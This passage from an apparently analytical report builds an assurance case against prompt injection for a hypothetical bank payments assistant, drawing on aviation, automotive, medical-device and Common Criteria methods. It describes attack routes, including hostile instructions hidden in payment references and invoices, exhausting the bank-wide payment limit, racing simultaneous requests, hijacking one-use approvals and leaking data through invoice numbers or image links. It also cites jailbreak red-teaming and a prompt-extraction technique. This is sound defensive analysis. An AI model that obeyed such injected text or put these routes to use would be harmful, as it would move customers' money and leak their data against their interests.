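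US bank supervisors have long had guidance on models, but it fits LLMs poorly. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge" by informed people who had not built them. A good reviewer does much the same with an assurance case. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, a definition that fits credit scoring better than a chatbot. When the agencies revised the guidance in April 2026, they left generative and agentic AI out of its scope. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have usable tools, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI.

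By the autumn of 2026, US and European regulators were looking at AI agents, the safeguards around them, and whether banks could recover from a serious disruption, according to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026) cites six unnamed people who described growing efforts by banking regulators to contain AI risks.

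State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its own examiners evaluate banks' everyday use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework is written for examiners, so it does not by itself require a bank to write an assurance case. But a bank that already has one can use it to answer an examiner who asks why its assistant is allowed to send money.

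The firmest deadline of the period seems to concern general cyber defences rather than prompt injection. The European Central Bank (ECB) told banks, including the European units of JPMorganChase and Citi, to fix gaps in their defences by 31 October (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). An earlier article, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026), attributes the concern to AI leaving banks less time to repair their systems before an attack. A bank could patch all its servers by the deadline and still have an AI assistant that follows instructions written in a payment reference. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman was also speaking about cyber incidents in general when she called on bank boards to take an active part in preventing them (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

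The US frameworks of 2026 are broader but voluntary for banks. In February the Treasury released an AI risk management framework for financial institutions, adapted from NIST's general one. Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, adds that NIST has begun a version for critical infrastructure and took comments until 6 October on a draft about testing AI systems. Watson sees attention shifting from what models can do to whether an organisation can show that a system behaved as intended. Goal 1 is stricter because it also covers payment references that no one has sent yet.

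NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI mentions both direct and indirect prompt injection, but NIST's general framework explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Assurance case required? | Prompt injection named? | Who reviews? | Tolerable risk stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | No | No | Provider or an outside assessor; authorities can inspect | No; the provider judges |
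| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | No | In the introduction only | The organisation or an assessor it chooses | No; the operator decides |
| NHS DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Yes | Not in the standards; named in the guidance on scribes | Safety officers of the supplier and the deploying organisation | No figure; "acceptable" |
| FDA device cybersecurity | No | No | FDA | No figure; "reasonable assurance" |
| EU payment rules | No | No | Auditors and the bank's supervisor | For all fraud: 0.01% by value, under the exemption for transfers up to €250 |
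| DORA | No | No | Testers and the bank's supervisor | No; the bank decides |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | No | In the 2024 supplement | The organisation itself | No; the organisation decides |

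## What do aviation, medical devices and security certification teach?

Long before LLMs existed, several industries had to justify relying on systems that nobody could test exhaustively. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. A bank that has to justify Goal 1 can borrow from these industries, but engineers developed most of the older methods for faults, which don't adapt to defences as attackers do.

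### Aircraft software without a failure rate

DO-178C is the standard that aviation authorities accept for software on board aircraft. Engineers assign the software a level based on what would happen if it failed, from A (a catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet: 71 at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. One objective is to exercise the code with tests derived from the requirements.

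Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system less than about once in a billion flight hours. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets no such figure for level A, its most stringent level, because nobody could run enough tests to support one. The argument is instead that disciplined development leaves few mistakes undetected. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They criticise current safety cases for the most capable AI models because these rely on the developer not having found problems before release.

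Two of the main techniques are tracing and coverage. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes unrequested functions. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

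The bank could apply the level A rule to its payment service. Suppose the service sends a payment if the customer has confirmed it, or if the payment keeps both the customer's daily total and the bank's daily total within their limits. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Customer confirmed? | Customer's total within €250? | Bank's total within €100,000? | Correct result |
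|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Send |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Send |

The top two tests would satisfy level B, since the decision is true in one and false in the other. But if a programmer had forgotten the bank-wide limit, the code would still pass both tests and fail only the third.

These techniques stop working for neural networks. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) finds that developers can meet many of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives with ordinary tests and reviews. Tracing is a problem because people cannot review a model's learned numbers as if they were written requirements. Code coverage is achievable but uninformative, because nearly every input to a neural network passes through the same multiplications and additions. A few questions about account balances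 could run every statement in the program without showing how the model handles hostile payment references.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) shows what a developer can put in their place. It describes a neural network, developed for level C, that reads runway signs. The developers directly met 14 of the 23 objectives in the paper's analysis and covered four by testing the model instead of the executable code. They justified the other five through the design of the surrounding system, which limits the effect of the network's mistakes. That last method suits the payments assistant best, because it doesn't depend on understanding the model.

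The aviation industry's draft standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is similarly cautious. It replaces some of the tracing with requirements for training data, the development process and the model's performance. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it allows them no higher than level C. The first issue omits information security, and the committee was still setting up a group on the subject in August 2025.

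An LLM would fit this standard badly. The bank usually buys the model from a supplier and cannot inspect its training data. A performance threshold also applies only to inputs like those in the test data, and an attacker looks for inputs that are different. The cap on severity is still relevant to LLMs, because designers should not let a component's failure cause a disaster if nobody can verify that component to a high level.

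General European rules for AI in aviation are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) proposed general standards in November 2025 and had not yet responded to comments by September 2026. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has drafted an extension of its technical guidance that covers more AI techniques and higher degrees of automation.

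### Limiting a component that nobody can verify

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, allows a plant to run on a controller that nobody has shown to be safe. For example, a chemical reactor might have a complicated controller that regulates its temperature and a simple shutdown device that cuts off the feed above a fixed temperature. The strict requirements apply to the shutdown device. If the controller does not meet the standard, the safety calculation must use a rate of at least one dangerous controller failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years. The shutdown device must also be independent enough to work when the controller fails.

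Aircraft engineers use an approach called run-time assurance. A complex function flies the aircraft while a simple, verified monitor checks that it stays within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to exceed those limits, a switch hands control to a simple backup. The safety argument has to cover the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not every possible behaviour of the complex function. For an LLM agent, the corresponding component is a reference monitor, which checks every action against a policy.

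This idea transfers to LLMs better than any other in safety engineering, with three changes. The first is that the bank's case should give the model, which is the untrusted component, no credit when arguing for Goal 1. A reactor controller fails occasionally, so the calculation can give it a little credit, but an attacker with a working injection can make the model fail at will.

Monitoring is also harder for the payment service than for a shutdown device, because the service has to withstand a long series of commands chosen to get past it, rather than catch an occasional bad one. A hijacked assistant might request two payments at the same instant, so that the service checks each against the limit before adding either to the total. Ordinary use might not expose this flaw for years.

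Finally, attackers can exploit the fallback. An aircraft needs a backup because it cannot stop in mid-air, whereas the payment service can refuse a payment or ask the customer to confirm it. But if injected text makes the assistant spend €250 for each of 400 customers, those payments use up the bank's €100,000 limit. Everyone else then has to confirm every payment for the rest of the day, and some will stop reading the confirmation screen.

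### Unknown situations on the road

Automated driving raises a problem closer to the LLM's, because a car can cause harm even when nothing in it has broken. Its camera may work perfectly, but the software may still mistake a plastic bag for a solid obstacle and brake hard. Similarly, an LLM can follow an instruction in a payment reference without having broken down. ISO 21448 deals with such cases in vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

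ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers deal with the known hazards by redesigning the car or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones with varied road tests, simulations and records from cars in service until they can argue that the remaining risk meets a target set in advance. They might derive the target from the accident rate of human drivers.

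Such an argument can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, to put a figure on situations nobody has seen. If a fleet records 10,000 unusual events, of which 20 are of a kind recorded only once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is roughly 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. This assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. Snow and plastic bags meet that assumption reasonably well. An attacker can read about old attacks and choose a new kind every time, so the estimate cannot bound the risk of injection. A million harmless payment references likewise provide evidence only about how the assistant handles ordinary references. ISO 21448 leaves cyberattacks to other standards.

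UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case has to address, but it doesn't set a minimum level of performance for the vehicle. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the case. For example, if a case claims that a car keeps a safe distance from cyclists, the developer can count how often it comes too close. A count above the threshold contradicts the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

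Such an indicator works whatever the cause of the failure. One unconfirmed payment that takes a customer's daily total above €250 would refute Goal 1, whether it came from an attack or a programming error. But the bank needs a way to detect the violation, and it could not detect from the totals alone that customer data had leaked through a payment's reference field.

### Infusion pumps and shared hazard lists

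Infusion pumps deliver drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Software errors and confusing screens were among the causes. In its 2010 draft guidance and 2014 final guidance, the FDA recommended that manufacturers submit an assurance case with a new pump. This recommendation introduced assurance cases to US device review, but it is not binding, and the FDA has not extended it to medical devices in general.

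The guidance also listed hazards for manufacturers to consider, grouped into categories such as electrical, software and use hazards. A shared list helps with the main weakness of the metal press example, where a hazard the author overlooked was also missing from the argument. A financial supervisor could publish a similar list of the channels through which attackers have reached assistants and the harms that followed. Attackers could also read the list and look for what it omits, but a bank that overlooked a listed channel, such as payment references, would at least have to explain why.

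A list of harms still needs to include attackers as possible causes. In 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital's network could change the dose. An engineer who looked only for faults might have listed "overdose" as a harm and checked for software errors, worn parts and typing mistakes without considering an intruder.

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases make products safer. Habli and colleagues favour them, but acknowledge critics who say robust evidence is lacking, and write that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. Habli and colleagues also warn that a case can turn into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the Nimrod Review, the official review of the loss of a British military aircraft. The FDA's experience is therefore a precedent for asking for assurance cases, but weak evidence that doing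 so reduces harm.

### Security rules for aircraft and cars

Feakins and colleagues point out that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields. DO-326A, a 2014 aviation standard, connects them. It covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" with an aircraft. Security engineers start from the failures in the safety assessment, ask how an attacker could cause each one, and require stronger protection where the consequences are worse.

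The bank can work in the same order, starting from the limits in Context 3 and asking who could make the assistant exceed them. But the word "unauthorized" is hard to apply here, because a stranger who sends two cents with a message is using the payment system as the bank intended. The bank has authorised the message but not its effect on the assistant, so the case has to define an attack by that effect.

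For cars, ISO/SAE 21434 requires a cybersecurity case, an argument that a vehicle or component is adequately secure. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines the risk analysis behind it. Engineers rate each attack's feasibility from very low to high, then combine that rating with the attack's impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility.

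The simplest method rates an attack's feasibility only by how the attacker reaches the component. It rates any attack that requires physical access "very low", even if the manufacturer has left a debugging port open, and attacks over a network "high". For a bank, this method would rate every injection through a payment reference as highly feasible, whatever limits the payment service enforces. A second method, based on a common scoring system for software flaws, also rates every physical attack "very low".

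The third method adds up points for the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. Breier and Hou applied it to four attacks on unprotected car electronics. The ratings of three attacks depended on who the attacker was and whether somebody had already published the method. One of these, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a security check, received all four ratings even though the component stayed the same. The first attacker may need months to find the right position and timing, but later attackers can start from the published procedure.

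Breier and Hou propose that a component should get no credit for resisting hardware attacks until the required evidence exists. The bank can adopt this rule almost unchanged. If it has no evidence about how hard its assistant is to hijack, it should rate the attack as easy.

### How Common Criteria rates an attacker

The points method comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme under which independent laboratories evaluate products such as smartcards and operating systems. The evaluation manual, published by Common Criteria (2022), defines attack potential as the effort needed to create an attack and show that it works. It assigns points to five factors:

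| Factor | Selected levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; four months 13; more than six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

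A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with Basic potential can carry out the attack. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

The laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. At the lowest of five levels of analysis, it searches public sources for known flaws. At the top two, it works methodically through the design documents. A product fails the top level if any attack with a total effort score of 24 or less succeeds, and it fails all five levels if an attack scoring 9 or less succeeds. The product may still have weaknesses that take more effort to exploit than the chosen level tests for, and the certificate does not cover them.

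"Secure" therefore means "resistant to attackers up to this strength", and a laboratory can refute that claim with one successful attack that requires no more than that strength. The claim is still a judgement based on the attacks the evaluators thought of. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) note that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high assurance levels, including some that let an attacker recover a private key. Common Criteria also states that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

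### Rating an injection attack

The payments assistant gets very different ratings depending on what counts as a successful attack. The attacker might only want to make the model request a payment that the customer did not ask for. Getting past the €250 limit, by contrast, would require a flaw in the payment service. With invented figures for time and expertise, the ratings might be:

| Factor | Hijack the model | Break the payment limit |
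|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three days: 1 | Four months: 13 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 4 (Basic) | 19 (Moderate) |

Knowledge adds no points because Context 2 already assumes that the attacker knows the design and every defence. The window of opportunity is more debatable, and Breier and Hou cite complaints from the car industry that analysts interpret this factor very differently. An attacker can practise on their own account, which suggests "unlimited". If the bank watches its logs closely enough to catch this practice, three days of trials might count as "moderate", and the total for hijacking the model would rise to 8, which would still be Basic.

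*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrates injections into Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared files. It rates most of them as needing a proficient attacker, a laptop, less than a day of preparation and the victim's email address. These requirements score 3 points on the Common Criteria scale, or 6 if the email address counts as restricted knowledge.

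A claim that the model itself resists injection would fail at every level, because a 4-point attack would defeat it. The payment limit would pass the first three levels and fail the top two. The bank can therefore make a meaningful claim about the limit even though its model would fail the easiest evaluation.

In an abstract for a talk at the 2026 ICCC, the annual Common Criteria conference, the speakers say the difficulty is that certification assumes the same input will always produce the same output, which LLMs do not guarantee. They propose new requirements for guardrails on uncertain outputs and, in the meantime, evaluation at EAL 2, the second lowest of the scheme's seven standard packages. But repeatable output would not make an LLM secure, since an attack that works every time is worse than one that works occasionally. EAL 2 also requires resistance to attackers with Basic attack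 potential, so the product would need protection outside the model to pass.

### Automated attackers

AI attackers undermine the scale because they can replace scarce resources it measures, such as time and expertise. Suppose an AI agent directed by a proficient user could find the flaw in the payment service within five days. Elapsed time would fall from 13 points to 1 and expertise from 6 to 3. The total would drop from 19 to 4 without any change to the bank's software, and the payment limit would fail every level.

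Common Criteria partly accounts for this. Its manual says that expertise or equipment can substitute for time, and that freely distributed tools may let people with little expertise attack a product. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) suggests that LLMs and available exploits may make the attacker's knowledge irrelevant to some ratings, and that the resources needed for the attack matter more.

However, the scale has no entry for money spent on computing. An AI service that anyone can subscribe to looks like standard equipment, while a model open only to selected organisations might count as specialised or bespoke. Releasing that model to the public could make it standard equipment. The manual classes the use of hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment. If hundreds of rented AI agents counted the same way, they would add 4 points to the attack on the payment limit, for a total of 8, which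 is still Basic.

The people who maintain such ratings are aware of the problem. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that certifies secure chips and device software, has a group working on attack ratings for software. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation by the group's chair, O'Donoghue (2026), lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit.

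The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, since repetition becomes much easier once somebody publishes a script, and then adds the two scores. For prompt injection, the bank should also score them separately but should not add them. A total that includes months of work on the first success may look reassuring, even though attacking a second victim may cost only another two-cent transfer. Similarly, O'Donoghue argues that losing the key to one connected device may be tolerable, but an attack that scales to many is catastrophic.

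A rating for the assistant therefore needs a date and a description of the AI tools the attacker may use, including how much computing power the attacker can buy. Without these, a rating of "resistant to a Moderate attacker" could become false when a new model comes out.

### What carries over to prompt injection

An argument from one of these fields applies to prompt injection if it holds for every input, or for every attacker up to a stated strength. Verified limits on an untrusted component qualify, as do thorough tests of the code that enforces those limits. Attack potential ratings also qualify if the bank revises them as attackers' tools improve. Hazard lists and performance indicators are still useful for exposing gaps and broken claims, but they cannot show that no unknown attack exists.

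Arguments based on how often bad inputs occur assume that failures do not adapt. This assumption affects the accident-based targets of automated driving, the credit that IEC 61508 allows an unverified controller, and performance thresholds for machine learning. Such arguments can support a claim that the assistant rarely misreads an honest invoice, but not a claim that it rarely misreads an invoice whose author has spent a week practising attacks on the assistant.

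The verified limits cover payments but not misleading answers. The bank's evidence about misleading answers has to come largely from test attacks on the model itself, with a stated attacker and budget.

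## How is the argument laid out?

To support Goal 1, the bank has to keep breaking it into smaller goals until it has direct evidence for each. Anything the smaller goals leave out is missing from the case, however good the evidence is. The bank has no finished example to copy, because nobody appears to have published an assurance case specifically for prompt injection.

A few publications come close to laying out such an argument. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) divides the aim of resisting manipulation into detecting known injection patterns and responding to them, but offers this as a design for programmers. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) study how attackers could combine prompt injection with conventional attacks on a healthcare system. They describe the threats but do not argue that the system withstands them. A blog post,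 *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, urges organisations to publish an assurance case instead of a catalogue of attack texts.

### Two cases for robust language models

The closest published cases are the two GSN arguments in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024), a paper from IBM and the German research institute fortiss. The arguments are meant to help developers show robustness under the EU AI Act. One covers LLMs that write or translate code, and the other covers LLMs that handle ordinary language. The paper defines an attack as any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend, even if the user meant no harm.

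They sort guardrails into five layers:

1. The interface, where access controls, length limits and warnings restrict or deter people before they submit anything.
2. Checks on the input, such as filters and classifiers.
3. The model itself, which its developer can train to reject harmful prompts.
4. Checks on the output, including keyword filters and human reviewers.
5. Whatever receives the output, for example a tool that runs generated code in isolation before anyone relies on it.

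Momcilovic and colleagues draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, as safety engineers do to explain accidents. Each slice has holes, and harm follows only when the holes line up. An attacker looks for an input that gets past every layer, so if two filters each miss 1% of attacks, the bank can't conclude that only one attack in 10,000 gets past both.

Momcilovic and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed despite the guardrails, because developers who buy a model can rarely examine its internals and nobody knows beforehand which combinations of inputs the guardrails cover. They therefore add a sixth layer, called reasoning and reporting, in which people track how well the guardrails work, investigate incidents, and inform users and authorities. This layer includes the assurance case, which its authors revise as new attacks appear.

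The assurance case for code covers programming tasks one at a time. Tests check whether a translated program still does what the original did, and other tools look for known weaknesses such as SQL injection. One counterclaim is that attackers may switch between contexts or use edge cases that the guardrails miss.

The case for ordinary language divides attacks into manual ones, such as jailbreaks written by a person, and automatic ones, which a program finds by optimisation. It relies largely on filters. A perplexity filter, for example, rejects text that a language model rates as very improbable, which catches the near-gibberish these programs often produce. The payment description in the bunq demonstration looked ordinary, so such a filter would probably have let it through.

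Momcilovic and colleagues think guardrails may be easier to build for code than for language, because code behaves more predictably. Similarly, it may be easier to enforce the payments assistant's payment limits than to prevent it from giving misleading answers.

A companion paper, *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to keep such a case up to date. It stores attacks and defences in an ontology, a machine-readable map of concepts and their relations, and links the entries to GSN nodes. One example entry gives a success rate of 0.5 for a prompt that mixes Chinese and English characters to extract a model's hidden instructions. New attacks enter the argument as counterclaims, and engineers can query the stored values when something changes. If an attacker got past a filter, a bank could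 use this to find every goal that relied on that filter. The work is at an early stage, with small examples, and people still have to write the arguments and the ontology by hand.

### From red-team effort to risk

Neither paper explains how much harm to expect if testers need three days to break a guardrail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make that kind of estimate for a different threat, in which a user jailbreaks a public AI assistant to get help causing large-scale harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote the case with several collaborators and presents it as one possible approach among others.

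The top claim is that the assistant raises the expected harm by no more than a threshold. To support it, the hypothetical developer takes four steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, a group that attacks the system with the developer's permission, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how much time each member spends on evading the safeguards.
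3. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team tests.
4. A mathematical model combines these times with expert estimates of how many people attempt such harm and how long they persist.

The expected yearly harm is R = a·D·∫p(t)f(t)dt, where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how much time people invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change p(t). Suppose a user of an unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests, where Q is the number of requests per day. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the evasion time estimated from the red team's results.

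Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people a year try, and that anyone who gets 300 answers has a 20% chance of success. Getting 300 answers takes 30 days without safeguards, and 40 people persist that long, so the model predicts eight successes a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days and only five people persist for 90, the model predicts one success a year. The developer then subtracts the successes that would have happened without the assistant and multiplies the rest by the damage per success.

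The case also allows for a sudden failure of the safeguards. In a simulation with example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because users still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer who kept a promise to fix or restrict the assistant within one month would therefore act in time.

Much of this reasoning fails for prompt injection, where the user is the victim. If the bank banned the account whose assistant made a malicious request, it would lock out the customer under attack. It can ask another bank to investigate the stranger who sent the transfer, but it may have no such way to trace the sender of an emailed invoice.

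The evasion time, E(r), grows with the number of requests when a user needs 300 answers and has to keep evading the safeguards, but an attacker with one working payment reference can reuse it. A month is far too long to respond, since an attacker who took the full €100,000 in Context 3 every day would have €3 million after 30 days. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of case is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

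The bank can subtract only the losses that would have happened without the AI assistant. Customers paid forged invoices before they had the assistant, so the bank can count only the additional losses from those. Planted instructions in payment references did nothing until software started to follow them, so the bank has to count all the losses they cause.

The claims about the tests are more useful to the bank. Clymer and colleagues require a red team that is well paid for success and has no conflicting interest, such as shares in the company. They also require the safeguards in the test to be no stronger than the deployed ones. But they compare the average red team member with the average novice attacker. The bank should compare its team with the best attacker in Context 2, because others can reuse what that attacker finds.

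### Templates for whole systems

Habli and colleagues offer a larger framework, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It is a GSN template with separate modules for ethics, the whole system, models built for one purpose, and general-purpose models such as LLMs. The system module covers safety inside and outside the intended operating conditions, then addresses each hazard in turn. Feakins and colleagues also start from hazards, and sort the controls on each by whether they apply during development, at deployment or afterwards.

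In the BIG structure, the payment limits would belong to the system module and tests of the LLM to the model module. The argument about the limits can then stay largely unchanged when the bank changes its model. The template is deliberately incomplete, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real AI systems.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and finds three common weaknesses. Authors often don't define an acceptable level of risk, and are inconsistent about the quality of their evidence, such as how recent or independent it is. At most about 10% of the studies link claims to monitoring after deployment. Its templates therefore require authors to state any thresholds they use, the quality criteria for evidence, and the changes that should trigger a new check.

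Lee and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a system might be unable to do something. Outside controls may prevent it, for example by letting the system call only approved tools, or the model may refuse. Goal 1 is a claim about outside controls. Refusals by the model don't support it, because they don't show what happens when the model complies.

### Attack types or actions

Security cases commonly divide a goal by threat. For example, a pattern in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) includes the goal that a system's architecture is protected against "identified security threats". It has a smaller goal for each of these threats, so the argument has no goal for a threat that nobody has identified.

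The bank could start from the ten risk categories for AI agents published by OWASP, a nonprofit that lists common software weaknesses. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), the categories include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and exploitation of people's trust, but leave some gaps. The categories also overlap. For example, an attack that plants a false note about a supplier's bank account hijacks a goal, poisons the memory and later misuses the payment tool.

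Overlaps in the list of attacks only cause extra work, but an attack missing from the list goes unexamined. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes prompt injection as a broad family of strategies. That family may include strategies nobody has described yet, so no reviewer can confirm that the list is complete.

An author can make the list of attacks complete by using categories that cover everything, as Momcilovic and colleagues almost do with manual and automatic attacks. But each category still contains attacks that nobody has thought of, and the next step in their argument is to look for common patterns.

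The bank's own software defines which actions the assistant can take. An LLM only produces tokens, which have an effect outside the model only if software acts on them or a person reads them. The assistant's software can run a tool from a fixed list, save text or show it to the customer, and a reviewer can check this against the code and the access rights. An attacker can invent a new way to request a payment, but can't add a tool to the list by putting instructions in an invoice.

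Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can list every hazard of an AI system before it runs, because developers discover some of its abilities only afterwards. The list of actions avoids this problem because a newly discovered ability may make the model better at misusing the payment tool but does not change what the payment service accepts.

A complete list can still be useless if one item is too broad. "Run any program" is a single action with unlimited effects, and the attack on Claude Code's unpacked archive used such an action. Reviewers also have to check what each action really does. For example, if the banking app loads pictures from web addresses in the assistant's answers, then showing an answer can send data to a stranger.

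*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies a stricter principle to ten example agents. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions" (quoted by Willison). The payments assistant does not meet this standard because a stranger's invoice can lead to an unconfirmed payment. The bank accepts this risk for convenience. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which restrictions on actions hold regardless of the model's reasoning but make the agent less flexible.

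### The top of the bank's case

The rest of the bank's case is invented, like the assistant. Goal 1 leaves out misleading answers, and its limits start afresh every day. To decide whether to run the assistant at all, the risk committee needs a wider goal above it:

- Goal 0: In any year, prompt injection through the assistant in Context 1 causes customers no more harm than Context 4 allows.
- Context 4, attached to Goal 0: The risk committee's written limits on yearly losses and on misleading answers.
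- Strategy 1, under Goal 0: Argue that the bank limits what a hijacked assistant can do, makes hijacking uncommon, and detects and repairs the harm that still occurs.
- Goal 1, under Strategy 1 (limitation): Worded as before, with Contexts 1 to 3 and Assumption 1.
- Goal 2, under Strategy 1 (prevention): In no more than a stated share of test scenarios can the attacker in Context 2 make the assistant mislead a customer or request a payment that the customer did not ask for.
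- Goal 3, under Strategy 1 (detection and recovery): When an injection succeeds, the bank stops the attack and compensates customers before the harm exceeds Context 4.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends a similar mix of restricted permissions, user confirmation, independent checks on plans, and monitoring. The layout adds a record of which measure supports which claim. Goal 1 does not depend on Goal 2, so the argument about payment limits still stands if a new attack doubles the model's failure rate. Goal 0 may no longer hold, because only Goals 2 and 3 address misleading answers.

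### Limitation, action by action

The bank divides Goal 1 by action:

- Strategy 2, under Goal 1: Argue over every action that the assistant's software can carry out, whichever channel the hostile text came through.
- Context 5, attached to Strategy 2: The actions are sending a payment without confirmation, proposing a payment for confirmation, reading the customer's transactions and emailed invoices, saving a note, and showing an answer.
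- Goal 1.1: The software can carry out no other action, and every payment it starts passes through the payment service.
- Solution 1.1: A review of the software's settings and access rights, with tests that the bank's other systems reject its requests.
- Goal 1.2: The payment service refuses every unconfirmed payment that would exceed the limits in Context 3.
- Solution 1.2: Tests of the limit code, including requests that arrive at the same instant.
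- Goal 1.3: A confirmed payment goes only to the payee and account number, and only for the amount, that the customer saw.
- Solution 1.3: A design review and tests of the confirmation screen.
- Goal 1.4: The text fields of a payment contain no customer data except the payer's name and the invoice number.
- Solution 1.4: A review of the code that fills in these fields.
- Goal 1.5: Reading records, saving notes and showing answers cannot move money or send data outside the bank.
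- Solution 1.5: Network rules, and tests of how the app displays answers.

Goal 1.1 is easy to overlook because it concerns paths that should not exist. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, shows that a gate, a component that checks an agent's calls before they take effect, gives an exact guarantee only if every relevant call goes through it and the information it checks is still the same when the call takes effect. The second condition is why Solution 1.2 includes simultaneous requests.

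For Goal 1.3, the bank has to decide exactly what the customer approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models this choice for an agent that sends messages. If the user approves one use of the sending tool, injected text can use up the approval before the user's own reply goes out. If the user approves the exact message, the paper finds the design secure, by its definition, for any model that does not keep obeying the injection forever. The user's replies still go out. A customer who taps "allow one payment" would be exposed in the same way as a user who approves one use of the sending tool, so each confirmation has to cover one payee, account number and amount.

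Goal 1.4 is hard to support because a hijacked model might choose the invoice number. The payment service can check that the number appears in the invoice, but the attacker may have written the invoice and filled it with thousands of numbers. The model could then pick the one that matches the customer's balance. To prevent this, ordinary code has to select the number without help from the model.

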